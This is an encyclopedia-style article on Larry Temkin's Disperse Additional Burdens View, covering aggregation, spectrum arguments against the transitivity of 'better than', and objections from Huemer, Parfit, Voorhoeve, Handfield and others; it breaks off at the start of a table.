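# Temkin's Disperse Additional Burdens View: Spreading Harms Across Many People

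## What the Disperse Additional Burdens View says

The Disperse Additional Burdens View holds, roughly, that it is generally better for very many people to carry a little extra each than for a few people to carry a lot, even if the total burden is larger. It partially answers a question that divides moral philosophers: whether a great many small harms to different people can be worse than one grave harm to a single person. Few people would hesitate to let a thousand strangers catch a cold if that kept one person from going blind. It is harder to know what to think when the thousand becomes a billion, or to explain why the number of people affected should matter so little here when it plainly matters elsewhere.

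The principle comes from Larry Temkin, a philosopher at Rutgers University, who set it out in the third chapter of *Rethinking the Good* (2012). In his review, Richard Kraut describes the book's main theme as the trade-off between quality and quantity, or how bad a harm is against how long it lasts or how many people suffer it. Temkin uses the principle in a larger argument that "better than" may not be transitive, so that A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

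Temkin probably first stated the principle in 2005, before the book. His article from that year, "A 'New' Principle of Aggregation", has almost the same title as the book's third chapter. *Aggregation Within Lives* (Temkin 2008) cites five pages of the article for one of the principles he relies on. It also cites the article for "problems of iteration", which arise when people apply the Disperse Additional Burdens View repeatedly.

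Temkin argues against additive aggregation, the practice of judging outcomes by adding up the benefits and burdens of everyone they affect. On this approach, small burdens can always outweigh a large one if enough people bear them. Total utilitarianism is its best-known form. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, a reply to Temkin, defines total utilitarianism as the view that the better of two outcomes is always the one with the greater sum of well-being. How well-being is divided among people matters only if it changes the sum.

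### The wording

In *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019), Temkin repeats the formulation from pages 67–68 of the book. The view is that, in general, when additional burdens fall on different people, it is better for a larger total to be spread over "a vastly larger number of people", each of whom bears only a "relatively small" addition within her life, than for a smaller total to fall on a few people who each bear a substantial addition.

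Suppose that *m* people each bear a burden of size *B* in the concentrated outcome, and *n* people each bear a burden of size *b* in the dispersed outcome. Under additive aggregation, the dispersed outcome is worse whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *m* × *B*. Under Temkin's principle, it is generally better even then, provided that *n* is vastly greater than *m*, *b* is small relative to a whole life, and *B* is not.

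The view is qualified by "in general", so it allows exceptions, and one odd case does not refute it. It is also vague, because it gives no figures for "vastly larger" or "relatively small". In *Vaulting Intuition*, a long critical notice of the book, Voorhoeve (2013) objects that similar qualifiers leave two neighbouring principles too vague to support the conclusions Temkin draws from them. The objection also applies to the Disperse Additional Burdens View, but it matters less for Temkin's own examples, which are far from any plausible boundary.

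An "additional" burden is the extra harm a person bears in one outcome compared with the alternative, regardless of how well off she is overall. A rich woman and a poor one can therefore bear the same additional burden. Whether a burden is "relatively small" depends on how it compares with the person's whole life. A week without enough food is a small burden relative to a seventy-year life, even though it doesn't seem small to the person going through it.

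The dispersed burden is larger in total than the concentrated one, so anyone who accepts the principle accepts that an outcome can contain more suffering overall and still be better.

Temkin's view is about which outcomes are better, not about what anyone should do. Kraut makes this point about a companion principle in the book. He says that if one state of affairs is better than another, impartial observers should hope for it, but whether a particular agent should bring it about depends largely on how that agent is related to the people involved. Temkin mentions the common view that a person ought to save her own mother rather than five strangers. Someone can hold that view and still think the survival of the five would be the better outcome. The ranking settles what to do only for consequentialists, who think that people should always produce the best outcome they can. *Each-We Dilemmas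 and Effective Altruism* notes that a philosopher could rewrite the principle as a claim about which actions to choose. A person might accept that different principle while rejecting Temkin's.

### Hunger and lollipops

Temkin illustrates the principle with an aid group that could either give a village farming equipment, which would relieve the hunger of 1,000 people for fifty years, or give grain to 4,000,000 people, which would relieve their hunger for one week. Fifty years is about 2,600 weeks, so the equipment provides 2.6 million weeks of relief in total and the grain provides 4 million. Temkin says many people still think the outcome with the equipment is better. He cites no survey for this, and Voorhoeve objects that Temkin offers no evidence in the book for a similar claim about common-sense morality.

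The principle is about burdens and the example is about benefits, but the benefits can easily be restated as burdens. Sending the equipment leaves 4,000,000 people hungry for a week in which they could have eaten, while sending the grain leaves 1,000 people hungry for fifty years. The total burden on the 4,000,000 is larger by 1.4 million weeks, and 4,000 times as many people share it.

A second case, which Temkin calls Lollipops for Life, uses much larger numbers. In outcome A, countless people live very long and enormously satisfying lives that include many licks of lollipops, while one innocent person suffers unbearable agony for eighty years and then dies a slow and lonely death. In outcome B, the countless people have the same lives minus one lick each, and the innocent person has a full, rich life. Most people judge B better. Total utilitarians have to say that A is better if there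 are enough people, because the small pleasures from the extra licks would add up to more than any finite amount of agony.

Many total utilitarians do say this. Temkin (2014) reports in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* that they offer sophisticated explanations of why nobody should trust intuitions about such cases. He calls their position admirably consistent but thinks they are wrong.

For those who share the intuition, the lollipop case is good evidence against simple addition, but it does not show that Temkin's Disperse Additional Burdens View is the right replacement. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* lists two other explanations of the common judgement, neither of which involves burdens or their dispersal. Perhaps no number of lollipop licks is as good as one flourishing life, because some goods are of a higher kind than others. Or perhaps the well-being of the worst-off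 person has special importance.

### Neighbouring principles

The principle is easy to confuse with a stronger one that Temkin calls the Second Standard View. Kraut restates that view in terms of harms. If one kind of harm is grave enough and another slight enough, it is worse for relatively few people to suffer the grave harm than for virtually any number of people in otherwise similar positions to suffer the slight one. In an example from the book, it is supposed to be worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for practically any number of people to have a slight cold. Lollipops for Life is a case of this sort, and so is the dispute over whether one person's torture is worse than specks of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people.

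The Disperse Additional Burdens View is weaker. It requires only that a larger total burden can be better than a smaller one when it is thinly spread, and the small burdens need not be trivial. Somebody could agree with Temkin about the aid group and still think that a week of hunger for each of ten billion people would be worse than fifty years of it for each of a thousand. She would accept the trade only up to some limit. Read strictly, Temkin's wording sets no limit on the larger total either, but "in general" leaves room for one, which "virtually any number" hardly does.

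The Disperse Additional Burdens View concerns what one outcome adds to a person's burdens compared with the other, whatever level she starts from. This distinguishes it from principles of concern for the worst off, such as maximin and prioritarianism, which are about levels of well-being. Under maximin, the goodness of an outcome depends on how its worst-off members fare. Prioritarianism, as Temkin defines it, is roughly the view that each person should fare as well as possible, with greater priority for improving someone's position the worse off she is in absolute terms.

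*Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* contains an example in which the Disperse Additional Burdens View conflicts with maximin and prioritarianism. In outcome A, ten people have well-being levels 1 to 10. In outcome B, the first nine are each two levels higher, at 3 to 11, and the tenth has dropped from 10 to 2. Nine people are therefore 2 units worse off in A than in B, a total of 18, while one person is 8 units worse off in B than in A. If 8 is a substantial burden and 2 a relatively small one, the Disperse Additional Burdens View favours A. Maximin favours B, where the worst-off person is at 2 instead of 1. Prioritarians should also favour B, because well-being is higher in B at every rank from worst off to best off.

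Nine people are hardly a "vastly larger number" than one, but the pattern also holds for larger groups. With a thousand people at levels 1 to 1,000, the same reshuffle gives a choice between a loss of 998 for one person and a loss of 2 for each of 999 others, and every position from worst off to best off is still higher in B. In both versions, the principle protects the person who would otherwise have been at or near the top, partly at the expense of the person at the bottom. The Second Standard View has a clause about people who are "(otherwise) similarly situated". Temkin's wording of the Disperse Additional Burdens View has no such clause, so the example applies to it directly. A defender could reply that the view holds only "in general" and treat this case as an exception.

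Priority for the worst off also fails to deliver what many people want from Temkin's principle. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* points out that if the extra weight given to the worst off is finite, trivial benefits to enough of the best-off people can still outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person. Similarly, special concern for the worst off can explain the common judgement in the lollipop case only if that concern is much stronger than in ordinary prioritarianism, since otherwise enough licks would justify the agony.

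A weaker idea than Temkin's is that spreading a burden is better when the total stays the same. Suppose the grain would reach only 2,600,000 people. Both options would then bring 2.6 million weeks of relief, so total utilitarians who count every week equally would rank them equally, and someone could prefer sending the equipment without accepting a larger total burden. If the grain would reach 4,000,000 people, sending the equipment instead would mean 1.4 million extra weeks of hunger. Preferring the equipment when the totals are equal is therefore poor evidence that someone accepts the Disperse Additional Burdens View.

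### The effect on a whole life

Temkin defends the principle by appealing to how a burden affects the life of the person who bears it. He argues that relieving someone's hunger for fifty years has a significant impact on their life, while relieving it for one week has relatively little impact on their life's overall quality. In the 2014 article, he argues more generally that people who evaluate outcomes care about the amount of utility, its distribution, and how that distribution affects people's lives.

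A total utilitarian can accept much of this. Long hunger stunts children and ruins health, so fifty years of it may well be far more than 2,600 times as bad for a person as one week. If so, the 1,000 villagers carry the larger total burden when burdens are measured in well-being rather than weeks, and simply summing them favours the farming equipment. The Disperse Additional Burdens View adds something to total utilitarianism only when the dispersed burden is still larger after counting the effects on whole lives.

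Voorhoeve gives a case of that kind in his discussion of the book's third chapter. A hundred people are each at 1 on a scale from 0, which is as bad as dying young, to 100, which is a long life in good health. Either one of them gains 99 units or each of them gains 1. The numbers come from the Standard Gamble, a method in health economics that measures the value of a state of health by the risk of death a person would accept to escape it, so they already reflect what a gain is worth to someone over her life. In terms of burdens, either 99 people go without one unit each or one person goes without 98.

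Utilitarians prefer the small gain for everybody, because it totals 100 units rather than 99. So do supporters of leximin, a refinement of maximin that looks first at the worst-off person, then at the next worst off, and so on. Temkin's principle favours raising one person from a state barely better than early death to a long and healthy life. Voorhoeve sides with the utilitarians, though he thinks Temkin argues the opposing case eloquently. Voorhoeve and Temkin disagree about whether transforming one life counts for more than the number of units gained.

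## Temkin's position: "better than" may not be transitive

Temkin thinks that when two burdens are close in size, the number of people who bear them can determine which outcome is worse. He resists adding burdens across people when one burden would ruin a life and the other would hardly affect it. Both ideas are plausible, but together they conflict with the transitivity of "better than". Transitivity requires A to be better than C, all things considered, whenever A is better than B and B better than C in the same sense.

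People rely on transitivity whenever they choose by comparing options two at a time. Temkin gives the example of a car buyer who has narrowed her search to seven models. She test-drives two, discards the worse one, compares the better one with a third, and so on until she has a winner after six comparisons. She has compared only six of the 21 possible pairs, so she relies on transitivity to conclude that none of the discarded cars is better than the winner. Expected utility theory, which underlies much of economics and decision theory, also assumes transitivity.

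### From severe depression to one bad day a month

Temkin calls the principle that favours adding the First Standard View. Stated in terms of harms, it holds that a slightly smaller harm to many more people is generally worse than a slightly greater harm to fewer people, which counts against dispersal. Suppose that ten people are each about to lose ten years of life, and the only way to prevent it is for a thousand others to lose nine years each. Spreading the burden would plainly make things worse. The Disperse Additional Burdens View does not imply otherwise, since nine years is not a "relatively small" burden, but the example shows that whether dispersal is better depends heavily on the gap between the two burdens.

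A spectrum argument closes that gap in small steps. Kraut retells one of Temkin's examples. In one outcome, ten people have level-eight depression, which makes them very seriously depressed six days a week on average. In the other, fifty people have level-seven depression, which is a little less severe and affects them five days a week. By the First Standard View, the second outcome is worse. Kraut adds that anyone who doubts that fifty people are enough can imagine one or two thousand instead. Temkin then compares the level-seven group with a much larger group at level six, and so on down to people who feel "pretty down" once a month.

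As an illustration, suppose that each group is five times as large as the one before. The groups then contain 10, 50, 250, 1,250, 6,250, 31,250, 156,250 and finally 781,250 people. If S8 is the outcome with ten people at level eight, S7 the outcome with fifty at level seven, and ">" means "is better than", the First Standard View gives seven judgements:

S8 > S7 > S6 > S5 > S4 > S3 > S2 > S1

By transitivity, S8 > S1, meaning that it would be better for ten people to be severely depressed nearly all the time than for 781,250 people to feel down once a month. The Second Standard View, on which a grave harm to a few can be worse than a trivial harm to virtually any number, implies the opposite, S1 > S8. This view does not apply to neighbouring levels, so it contradicts none of the seven judgements, only the ranking S8 > S1 that follows from them by transitivity.

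With these numbers, the weaker Disperse Additional Burdens View is enough to produce the contradiction. The burden at level one is small relative to a life, and 78,125 times as many people share it. Someone could therefore face the contradiction without having any opinion about "virtually any number" of people. She might escape it if each group had to be, say, a thousand times the size of the last. There would then be 10²² people at level one, which might well exceed the limit of a person who accepts dispersal only up to some number.

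### Torture or mosquito bites

The same kind of argument works within a single life, where fairness between people is not an issue. Temkin asks his audiences to imagine two very long lives. One includes fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture. The torture has no lasting effects, and a pill removes the memory of it afterward. The other life includes sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the lives are.

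He also asks whether it would be better to have a pain of a certain intensity or a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain. But if they are right at every level of intensity, a series of small steps, each a change for the worse, leads from two years of torture to a lifetime of one extra mosquito bite a month. If "better than" is transitive, the torture would then be better than the bites.

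Temkin credits the philosopher Stuart Rachels with the first spectrum argument against transitivity, in 1993. A 1987 article by Temkin had prompted Rachels to think about the subject, but Rachels came up with the argument himself. His doctoral dissertation, *Hedonic Value* (Rachels 1998), gives two counterexamples to transitivity, one about headaches and one about long periods of pain.

At a lecture in 2012, all of the roughly forty people present chose the shorter pain, and all but one chose the extra mosquito bite. Temkin has put such questions to thousands of people and estimates that over 95% gave the usual answer to each. His argument relies on the same people giving both answers. If both figures hold for the same group, more than 90% of them must have done so.

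These polls are good evidence that people who attend philosophy lectures readily make the two judgements, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. People who raise their hands in public can see how others vote, and Temkin's overall figure is an estimate. Voorhoeve knows of only one relevant study, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in which a minority of respondents accepted both the adding and the limit on adding. That study was about benefits to different people, so it does not directly contradict Temkin's polls about pain within a life, but it makes generalising from them risky.

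Even unanimous answers could be mistaken. Voorhoeve points to research on how people compare options that differ in two ways. When two pains are almost equally intense, people give too much weight to how long they last. When one pain is torture and the other is a mosquito bite, people focus mostly on the difference in intensity. These tendencies could produce the whole pattern of answers even if "better than" is transitive.

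Temkin replies that no one would choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. This seems hard to deny, but Voorhoeve notes that if the pain eased by one unit and doubled in length at every step, the final pain would last longer than the universe has existed. To fit into anything like a human lifespan, the series would need bigger drops in intensity, which make it easier to believe that one of the judgements is wrong.

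### Does an outcome's value depend on the alternative?

Temkin explains the conflict by distinguishing two views of what makes outcomes good. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. He pictures each outcome as having a score that stays the same whatever it is compared with. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, so "better than" must be transitive.

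On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can change depending on which alternatives are being compared. Kraut illustrates this with three baseball teams. A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. If the better of two teams is the one that wins, each team is better than one rival and worse than the other.

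The two Standard Views fit this pattern. When people compare neighbouring levels of depression, they roughly multiply severity by the number of people affected. When they compare the two ends of the spectrum, they instead ask what each burden does to a person's life. The Disperse Additional Burdens View also fits, because whether a burden counts as one to spread depends partly on the burden it is traded against. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, says more generally that a principle is essentially comparative if it applies when someone compares A with B but not when she compares A with C.

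Some philosophers, including John Broome, think transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". Temkin accepts that people can use the words that way. But he is interested in which outcome there is most reason to prefer from an impartial point of view, given everything relevant to that comparison. Whether the same factors are relevant in every comparison is then a question about value, and we cannot settle it by defining "better than" as transitive.

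He also offers an everyday example. He once had to choose between no fireplace, an $800 fireplace, and a $1,100 double-sided one that would heat two rooms. The double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300, and the ordinary one seemed better than nothing, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Kraut is unconvinced and thinks it more likely that Temkin didn't know how often he would use the fireplace or how much he would enjoy it.

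Not everyone accepts that the dispute over transitivity comes down to these two views. Muñoz (2023), in *Sources of Transitivity*, argues that cycles can arise even when the value of every outcome is fixed, provided that value has several dimensions. His simplest case has three people choosing one snack for everybody:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
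| Betty | Bananas | Cherries | Apples |
| Chico | Cherries | Apples | Bananas |

In a vote among three people, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples, each by two votes to one. If the better snack is the one that most people prefer, "better than" forms a cycle, although nobody's preferences have changed. Muñoz doesn't think majority rule is a plausible theory of value, because it ignores how much each person gains or loses.

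Muñoz has a better rule for spectrum arguments. Imagine 100 populations, the first with 10¹¹ people at welfare level 100. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before it, at a welfare level one lower, so the last has 10¹¹⁰ people at level 1. Muñoz gives each population two fixed scores, one for average welfare and one for total welfare. If the averages of two populations differ by less than 99, the one with the higher total is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Each later population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

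Muñoz's theory is the kind that Temkin said was missing. In his reply to Ingmar Persson, who also wanted to explain spectrum arguments by internal features, Temkin complained that nobody had given "even the broadest sketch" of how that could work without transitivity. Muñoz's sketch is clear enough, though the importance of total welfare in it still depends on what a population is compared with. Muñoz concedes that if two theories always rank outcomes the same way, some philosophers would regard them as the same theory.

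Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* also challenges the link between comparative value and cycles from the other direction. Voorhoeve thinks that a fuller description of the options removes the cycle. Suppose that relieving billions of people of a very slight impairment is better than relieving ten thousand of a considerable one, but worse than saving one young person's life. On Voorhoeve's account, "relieving a slight impairment when a life is at stake" and "relieving a slight impairment when no life is at stake" are different options with different values, and transitivity holds among options described this way. Temkin objects that the buyer with seven cars could no longer judge each car independently of the others. Voorhoeve replies that the main reason to want transitivity is to avoid situations in which every available option is worse than some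 other, rather than convenience.

### Temkin's conclusion

Temkin argued for years that transitivity fails, but he now says this claim was too strong. He thinks his arguments show that transitivity and the two Standard Views cannot all be true, but he doesn't claim to know which of them is false. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who drops one, cannot bear to lose it, and catches it by dropping another.

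Critics who defend transitivity therefore do not contradict Temkin's conclusion, since giving up one of the Standard Views would also remove the inconsistency. Kraut goes further than Temkin in finding it easier to doubt that transitivity is a necessary truth than to doubt either Standard View, because the Standard Views are only claims about what is sometimes or generally true.

### The sorites charge and the money pump

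Spectrum arguments look like the sorites paradox, in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair is not bald. Temkin replies that the sorites depends on vague words and tiny differences, whereas the steps in his spectra are large enough for anyone to notice. For example, people think fifty people at level seven is a worse outcome than ten at level eight. Kraut considers this defence completely successful. He says a critic can still reject the First Standard View, but needs a better reason than that one hair might separate the bald from the rest.

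Another objection is the money pump. Suppose someone has A and thinks A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. She would pay a little each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She would end up with A again, but with less money. Michael Huemer, who reviewed Temkin's book in 2013, concludes that at least one of her three judgements must be mistaken.

Temkin and Rachels both answer that a person with intransitive preferences can refuse to keep trading. The money pump shows that repeatedly acting on such preferences would be foolish, but a person who would rather not go broke has a good reason to stop. Voorhoeve agrees that the money pump is not decisive, although he defends transitivity on other grounds.

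Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks this answer leaves a worse problem unsolved. He describes twelve unpleasant experiences, from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to many years of a mosquito bite. Someone may choose any one of them, but only once, and pays nothing. If the experiences form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so she might as well choose at random and end up with the torture, which is absurd.

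One possible answer, from Kraut, is that people whose best standard produces a cycle can fall back on a second-best standard that doesn't. Such a standard could rule out the torture, but its supporters would have to explain why people should switch to it at that point.

### Incomplete rankings

Handfield's own solution is to keep transitivity and deny that every neighbouring pair has a better member. His imaginary subject prefers the mosquito bite to the torture and usually prefers the shorter, more intense experience to its neighbour. But he can't decide between many years of migraine and a shorter period of flu, and he won't swap either for the other even for a small bonus. If he thought they were exactly equal, he would swap to get the bonus, so he seems to regard them as unranked.

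There must be at least two such gaps. If flu and migraine were the only unranked pair, the other comparisons would run round the circle from migraine to the mosquito bite, then to torture and back up to flu. By transitivity, migraine would then be better than flu. With two gaps, the circle breaks into separate chains, leaving two options that nothing beats, neither of which is the torture.

This solution rejects the First Standard View for at least two steps. Handfield thinks we have more reason to doubt that view than the judgement about torture and the mosquito bite, because the view has to be right about every neighbouring pair in the series, while the judgement concerns only one pair. He admits he cannot say with confidence where the gaps are, but Temkin cannot say where transitivity fails either. Incomplete rankings are also a less drastic change to ordinary ideas about value than intransitive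 ones.

### Arguments that do not assume transitivity

Huemer also has an argument against cycles that involves no trading. He imagines 100 pains. Pain 1 is a year of horrific torture, each later pain is slightly less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long, and pain 100 is barely noticeable. Someone must suffer either all the odd-numbered pains or all the even-numbered ones.

If we match pain 1 with pain 2, pain 3 with pain 4, and so on up to 99 and 100, the even-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the even-numbered collection seems worse. If we instead match pain 100 with pain 1, pain 2 with pain 3, and so on up to 98 and 99, the odd-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the odd-numbered collection seems worse. This includes the pairing of pain 1 with pain 100, because torture is supposed to be worse than barely noticeable discomfort. The two collections cannot each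 be worse than the other. Huemer avoids this result by denying that pain 1 is worse than pain 100.

The argument assumes that if every part of one collection is worse than its counterpart in another, the whole collection is worse, but it does not rely on transitivity. Supporters of the Essentially Comparative View could deny this assumption. Supporters of the Disperse Additional Burdens View have a particular reason to deny it, because dispersing burdens repeatedly can leave everyone worse off even if each dispersal seems better on its own. But denying it is hard to justify, since it is about as plausible as transitivity.

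In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) constructs a series of 26 outcomes that mix pleasure and pain. The first has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense and lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly less intense and lasts twice as long. The last outcome has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of very mild pain.

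The reasoning behind spectrum arguments implies that each outcome is worse than the one before. But people who think that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony, and no amount of mild pleasure is as good as ecstasy, should judge the first outcome bad and the last one good. So somewhere in the series, a good outcome must directly follow one that is not good, yet be worse than it.

Nebel thinks a good outcome can't be worse than one that isn't good, even on Temkin's own understanding of "better". If it were, people would have most reason to want the good outcome and most reason to prefer the other outcome to it, but not most reason to want the other outcome. Temkin has suggested that a word like "hairy" allows this kind of case, because a head with a large bald spot might count as bald but have so much hair elsewhere that it is hairier than a head that isn't bald. Nebel answers that if the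 hair elsewhere makes the head hairier, it should also help to make it hairy. The only other reply he sees is that nothing is good or bad, which he considers absurd.

The series is also a problem for incomplete rankings. Nebel finds it plausible that if one thing is bad and another comparable thing is not, the bad one is worse. Suppose the first outcome is bad and the second is either worse or unranked against it. If the second were not bad, it would be better than the first, so it must be bad too. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the last outcome is also bad. Handfield could reply that unranked outcomes are not comparable, but this is hard to believe because neighbours in the series are so alike.

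Nebel tentatively returns to the sorites. Temkin replied that the steps in his spectra are easy to notice, but Nebel thinks that words with several dimensions, such as "healthy", can produce a sorites with large steps. A slight rise in blood sugar should not make a healthy person unhealthy if her blood pressure improves a great deal at the same time. But after enough of these exchanges, her blood sugar would be so high that she would be ill however good her blood pressure was. If spectrum arguments work in the same way, the First Standard View fails at some step in the middle of the series, even if nobody can find it. The Disperse Additional Burdens View could still be right about the two ends.

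## The objection from repeated choices: spreading burdens can leave people worse off

Spreading a burden spares one person a large harm but imposes a small one on many others. If people do this repeatedly within the same group, the small harms accumulate. Huemer gives a version of the problem with simple numbers.

In a group of 1,010 people, a thousand each face 1,000 days of pain, and the other ten face none. For each of the thousand, someone can replace that person's 1,000 days with one day of pain for everyone in the group, including that person. All the days of pain are equally unpleasant.

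The first dispersal spares one person 999 days of pain and gives the other 1,009 people one more day each. The group now has ten more days of pain, but nobody bears more than one extra day, so this is an improvement according to the Disperse Additional Burdens View. Every later dispersal also spares one person 999 days and gives everyone else one more.

| Dispersals so far | Days for each person already relieved | Days for each person not yet relieved | Days for each of the other ten | Total days |
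|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 1 | 1,000,010 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,005,000 |
| 999 | 999 | 1,999 | 999 | 1,009,990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 1,010,000 |

At the end, everyone has 1,000 days of pain. The thousand people who were going to suffer that much anyway are no better off, and ten people who would have had no pain have almost three years of it. According to the Pareto principle, if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better. So it would have been better to leave every burden where it was.

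If O0 is the outcome with no dispersals, O1 the outcome after one, and so on, the Disperse Additional Burdens View gives a long chain of judgements:

O1000 > O999 > … > O1 > O0

If the Disperse Additional Burdens View holds at every step, then transitivity implies that O1000 is better than O0. But the Pareto principle implies that O0 is better than O1000, so the view can hold at every step only if transitivity or the Pareto principle is false.

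This second argument for Temkin's challenge to transitivity is simpler than the spectrum arguments. The pain never changes in intensity, so nobody has to compare torture with mosquito bites. A single principle supports every step, and the Pareto principle, which few people want to deny, supports the judgement about the two ends. Someone who thinks that the relevant factors change with the comparison can accept the whole cycle. In each neighbouring pair, one person escapes a heavy burden, but between O0 and O1000 nobody escapes anything, so only the extra pain matters. A total utilitarian will reject the Disperse Additional Burdens View instead, since total pain rises by ten days at every step.

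### A year against a minute

Derek Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, gave an earlier version of this objection in which everybody loses. He argues against the claim that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute. Suppose that each person in a community of just over a million could in turn receive the extra year, and that the alternative each time is one more minute for everybody else. If the community always chooses the year, each person gains one year but misses about a million minutes, or nearly two years. Everyone's life is about a year shorter than it could have been. The same reasoning applies to saving one person from a year of pain rather than a million people from a minute of it.

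In *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration*, Richard Chappell (2012) quotes this passage and considers it a straightforward refutation of the view that preventing one great harm matters more than preventing very many small ones.

Parfit's version is harder to resist than Huemer's in one respect. An egalitarian might say that Huemer's final outcome is better in at least one way, because everyone suffers equally, and might even doubt the Pareto principle for that reason. In Parfit's case, people are as well off as each other whichever policy the community follows, so equality gives no reason to prefer the policy that is worse for everyone.

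The claim Parfit argues against is stronger than Temkin's principle because it concerns what people ought to do and covers "any number" of people. But limiting how many people a burden may be spread over doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that spreading one person's burden over a group increases the total burden. If the group does this once for each member, everyone is relieved once and bears a small share whenever another member is relieved, and the shares add up to more than the relief. This is true for a group of any size.

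Spreading burdens can leave everyone worse off even in Temkin's example of the aid group. Say there are 4,001 villages of 1,000 people, and the group repeatedly chooses between farming equipment for one village and a week's grain for the 4,000 others. If it always sends equipment, and every village has its turn, each person gets 2,600 weeks of relief from hunger. If it always sends grain, each person gets 4,000 weeks, which is about 27 years more.

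### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit's most famous example of spreading harm differs from these cases because each addition is too small to notice. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes the Bad Old Days, when each of a thousand torturers has his own victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of these Harmless Torturers makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

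Parfit thinks that an unnoticeable change in pain can be a burden, though this is less obvious than it is for a day of pain. If unnoticeable changes never made pain worse, and "at least as bad as" were transitive for pains, then a thousand turns of the switch would leave the victim no worse off than none. In one of his last talks, Parfit compared such changes to the movement of a clock's hour hand, which nobody can see.

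Parfit considers two explanations of why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly: each inflicts a large total amount of suffering, thinly spread over a thousand people, or each knowingly joins a group that together inflicts severe pain. To test these, he imagines that only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and presses the button once. If the total suffering each act causes is what makes it wrong, this torturer acts just as wrongly as before. Parfit is inclined to think so, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to rely on the explanation about groups.

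Supporters of the Disperse Additional Burdens View must resist the explanation based on totals, because it implies that a burden is equally bad however thinly it is spread. But they can accept the explanation about groups and say that each dispersal would be for the best on its own, though people may still act wrongly by together causing a disaster.

### The reservoir

Temkin uses a case with many agents to argue that spreading burdens can lead to an Each-We Dilemma, a term he borrows from Parfit. In such a dilemma, each person does what is individually best by the standards of some theory, but together they do worse by those standards. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners who each pursue their own interests get ten years each, when they could have had two. The conflict there comes from self-interest, but Temkin argues that people who all want the impartially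 best outcome can also face an Each-We Dilemma.

In his example, a woman called Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will survive with severe brain damage. If she dives straight in, the child will be unharmed, but the watch battery will leak toxic chemicals into the drinking water of 1,000,000 people and many animals, with a very small effect on each. Even if the total harm from the pollution is greater than the harm to the child, the Disperse Additional Burdens View favours diving in. Suppose that 30,000 other people are in the same position, each with a different child to save. Each produces the best outcome available to her by diving in, whatever the others do, but 30,000 batteries may do serious harm to everyone who drinks the water.

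Matthew Clark and Theron Pummer assign numbers to the case in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*. The child's burden is 10,000, and one battery imposes a burden of 1 on each of the 1,000,000 drinkers. If 30,000 rescuers dive in with their watches on, each drinker bears 30,000. If they all take off their watches first, 30,000 children bear 10,000 each. Diving straight in therefore burdens over thirty times as many people, each three times as heavily.

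The Pareto principle does not settle this comparison, because the children are better off if the rescuers dive straight in. Even so, the final result is clearly worse, since the burdens are both heavier and more numerous. It is harder to say when the dives start to do more harm than good collectively. With 10,000 rescuers, each drinker would already bear as much as a brain-damaged child, so the collective result must become worse at some earlier point. The Disperse Additional Burdens View does not identify that point, because under it every rescuer compares the same burdens, 10,000 for one child against 1 for each drinker.

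One rescuer also cannot prevent the disaster by refusing to continue, although someone making all the choices herself could. If Uhuru alone takes off her watch, she spares each drinker one unit out of thousands, but a child suffers brain damage.

Temkin uses the same structure to explain a worry about foreign aid. The economist Angus Deaton argues that large flows of aid make governments in poor countries less responsive to their citizens, so aid may do more harm than good. Many people find this hard to believe because their own donation might save a life, while its effect on any citizen's relationship with the government is immeasurably small. Temkin answers that, by the standard of the Disperse Additional Burdens View, each donation might do more good than harm even if all the donations together do more harm than good. Someone who only adds up the effects cannot say this about donations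 whose effects are independent of one another, because if the total is negative, at least some of the donations must have done more harm than good.

Temkin presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that aid works this way. He also doubts Deaton's advice, because the countries in greatest need already have bad governments, and withholding aid would abandon people now for reforms that might never come. In the book he later developed from the article, Temkin also reaches no decisive verdict on contributing to aid.

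### Anonymity

Clark and Pummer object that the Disperse Additional Burdens View conflicts with a plausible understanding of impartiality called Anonymity, on which an outcome's value depends only on the pattern of well-being levels and not on who has which level. For example, an outcome with Ann at 1, Beth at 10 and Cathy at 100 is just as good as one in which Ann and Cathy trade places.

Their example is the one with ten people in which nine gain 2 units and the tenth loses 8. The last column below contains the same levels as B, but assigns them to different people:

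| Person | Level in A | Level in B | Level in B rearranged |
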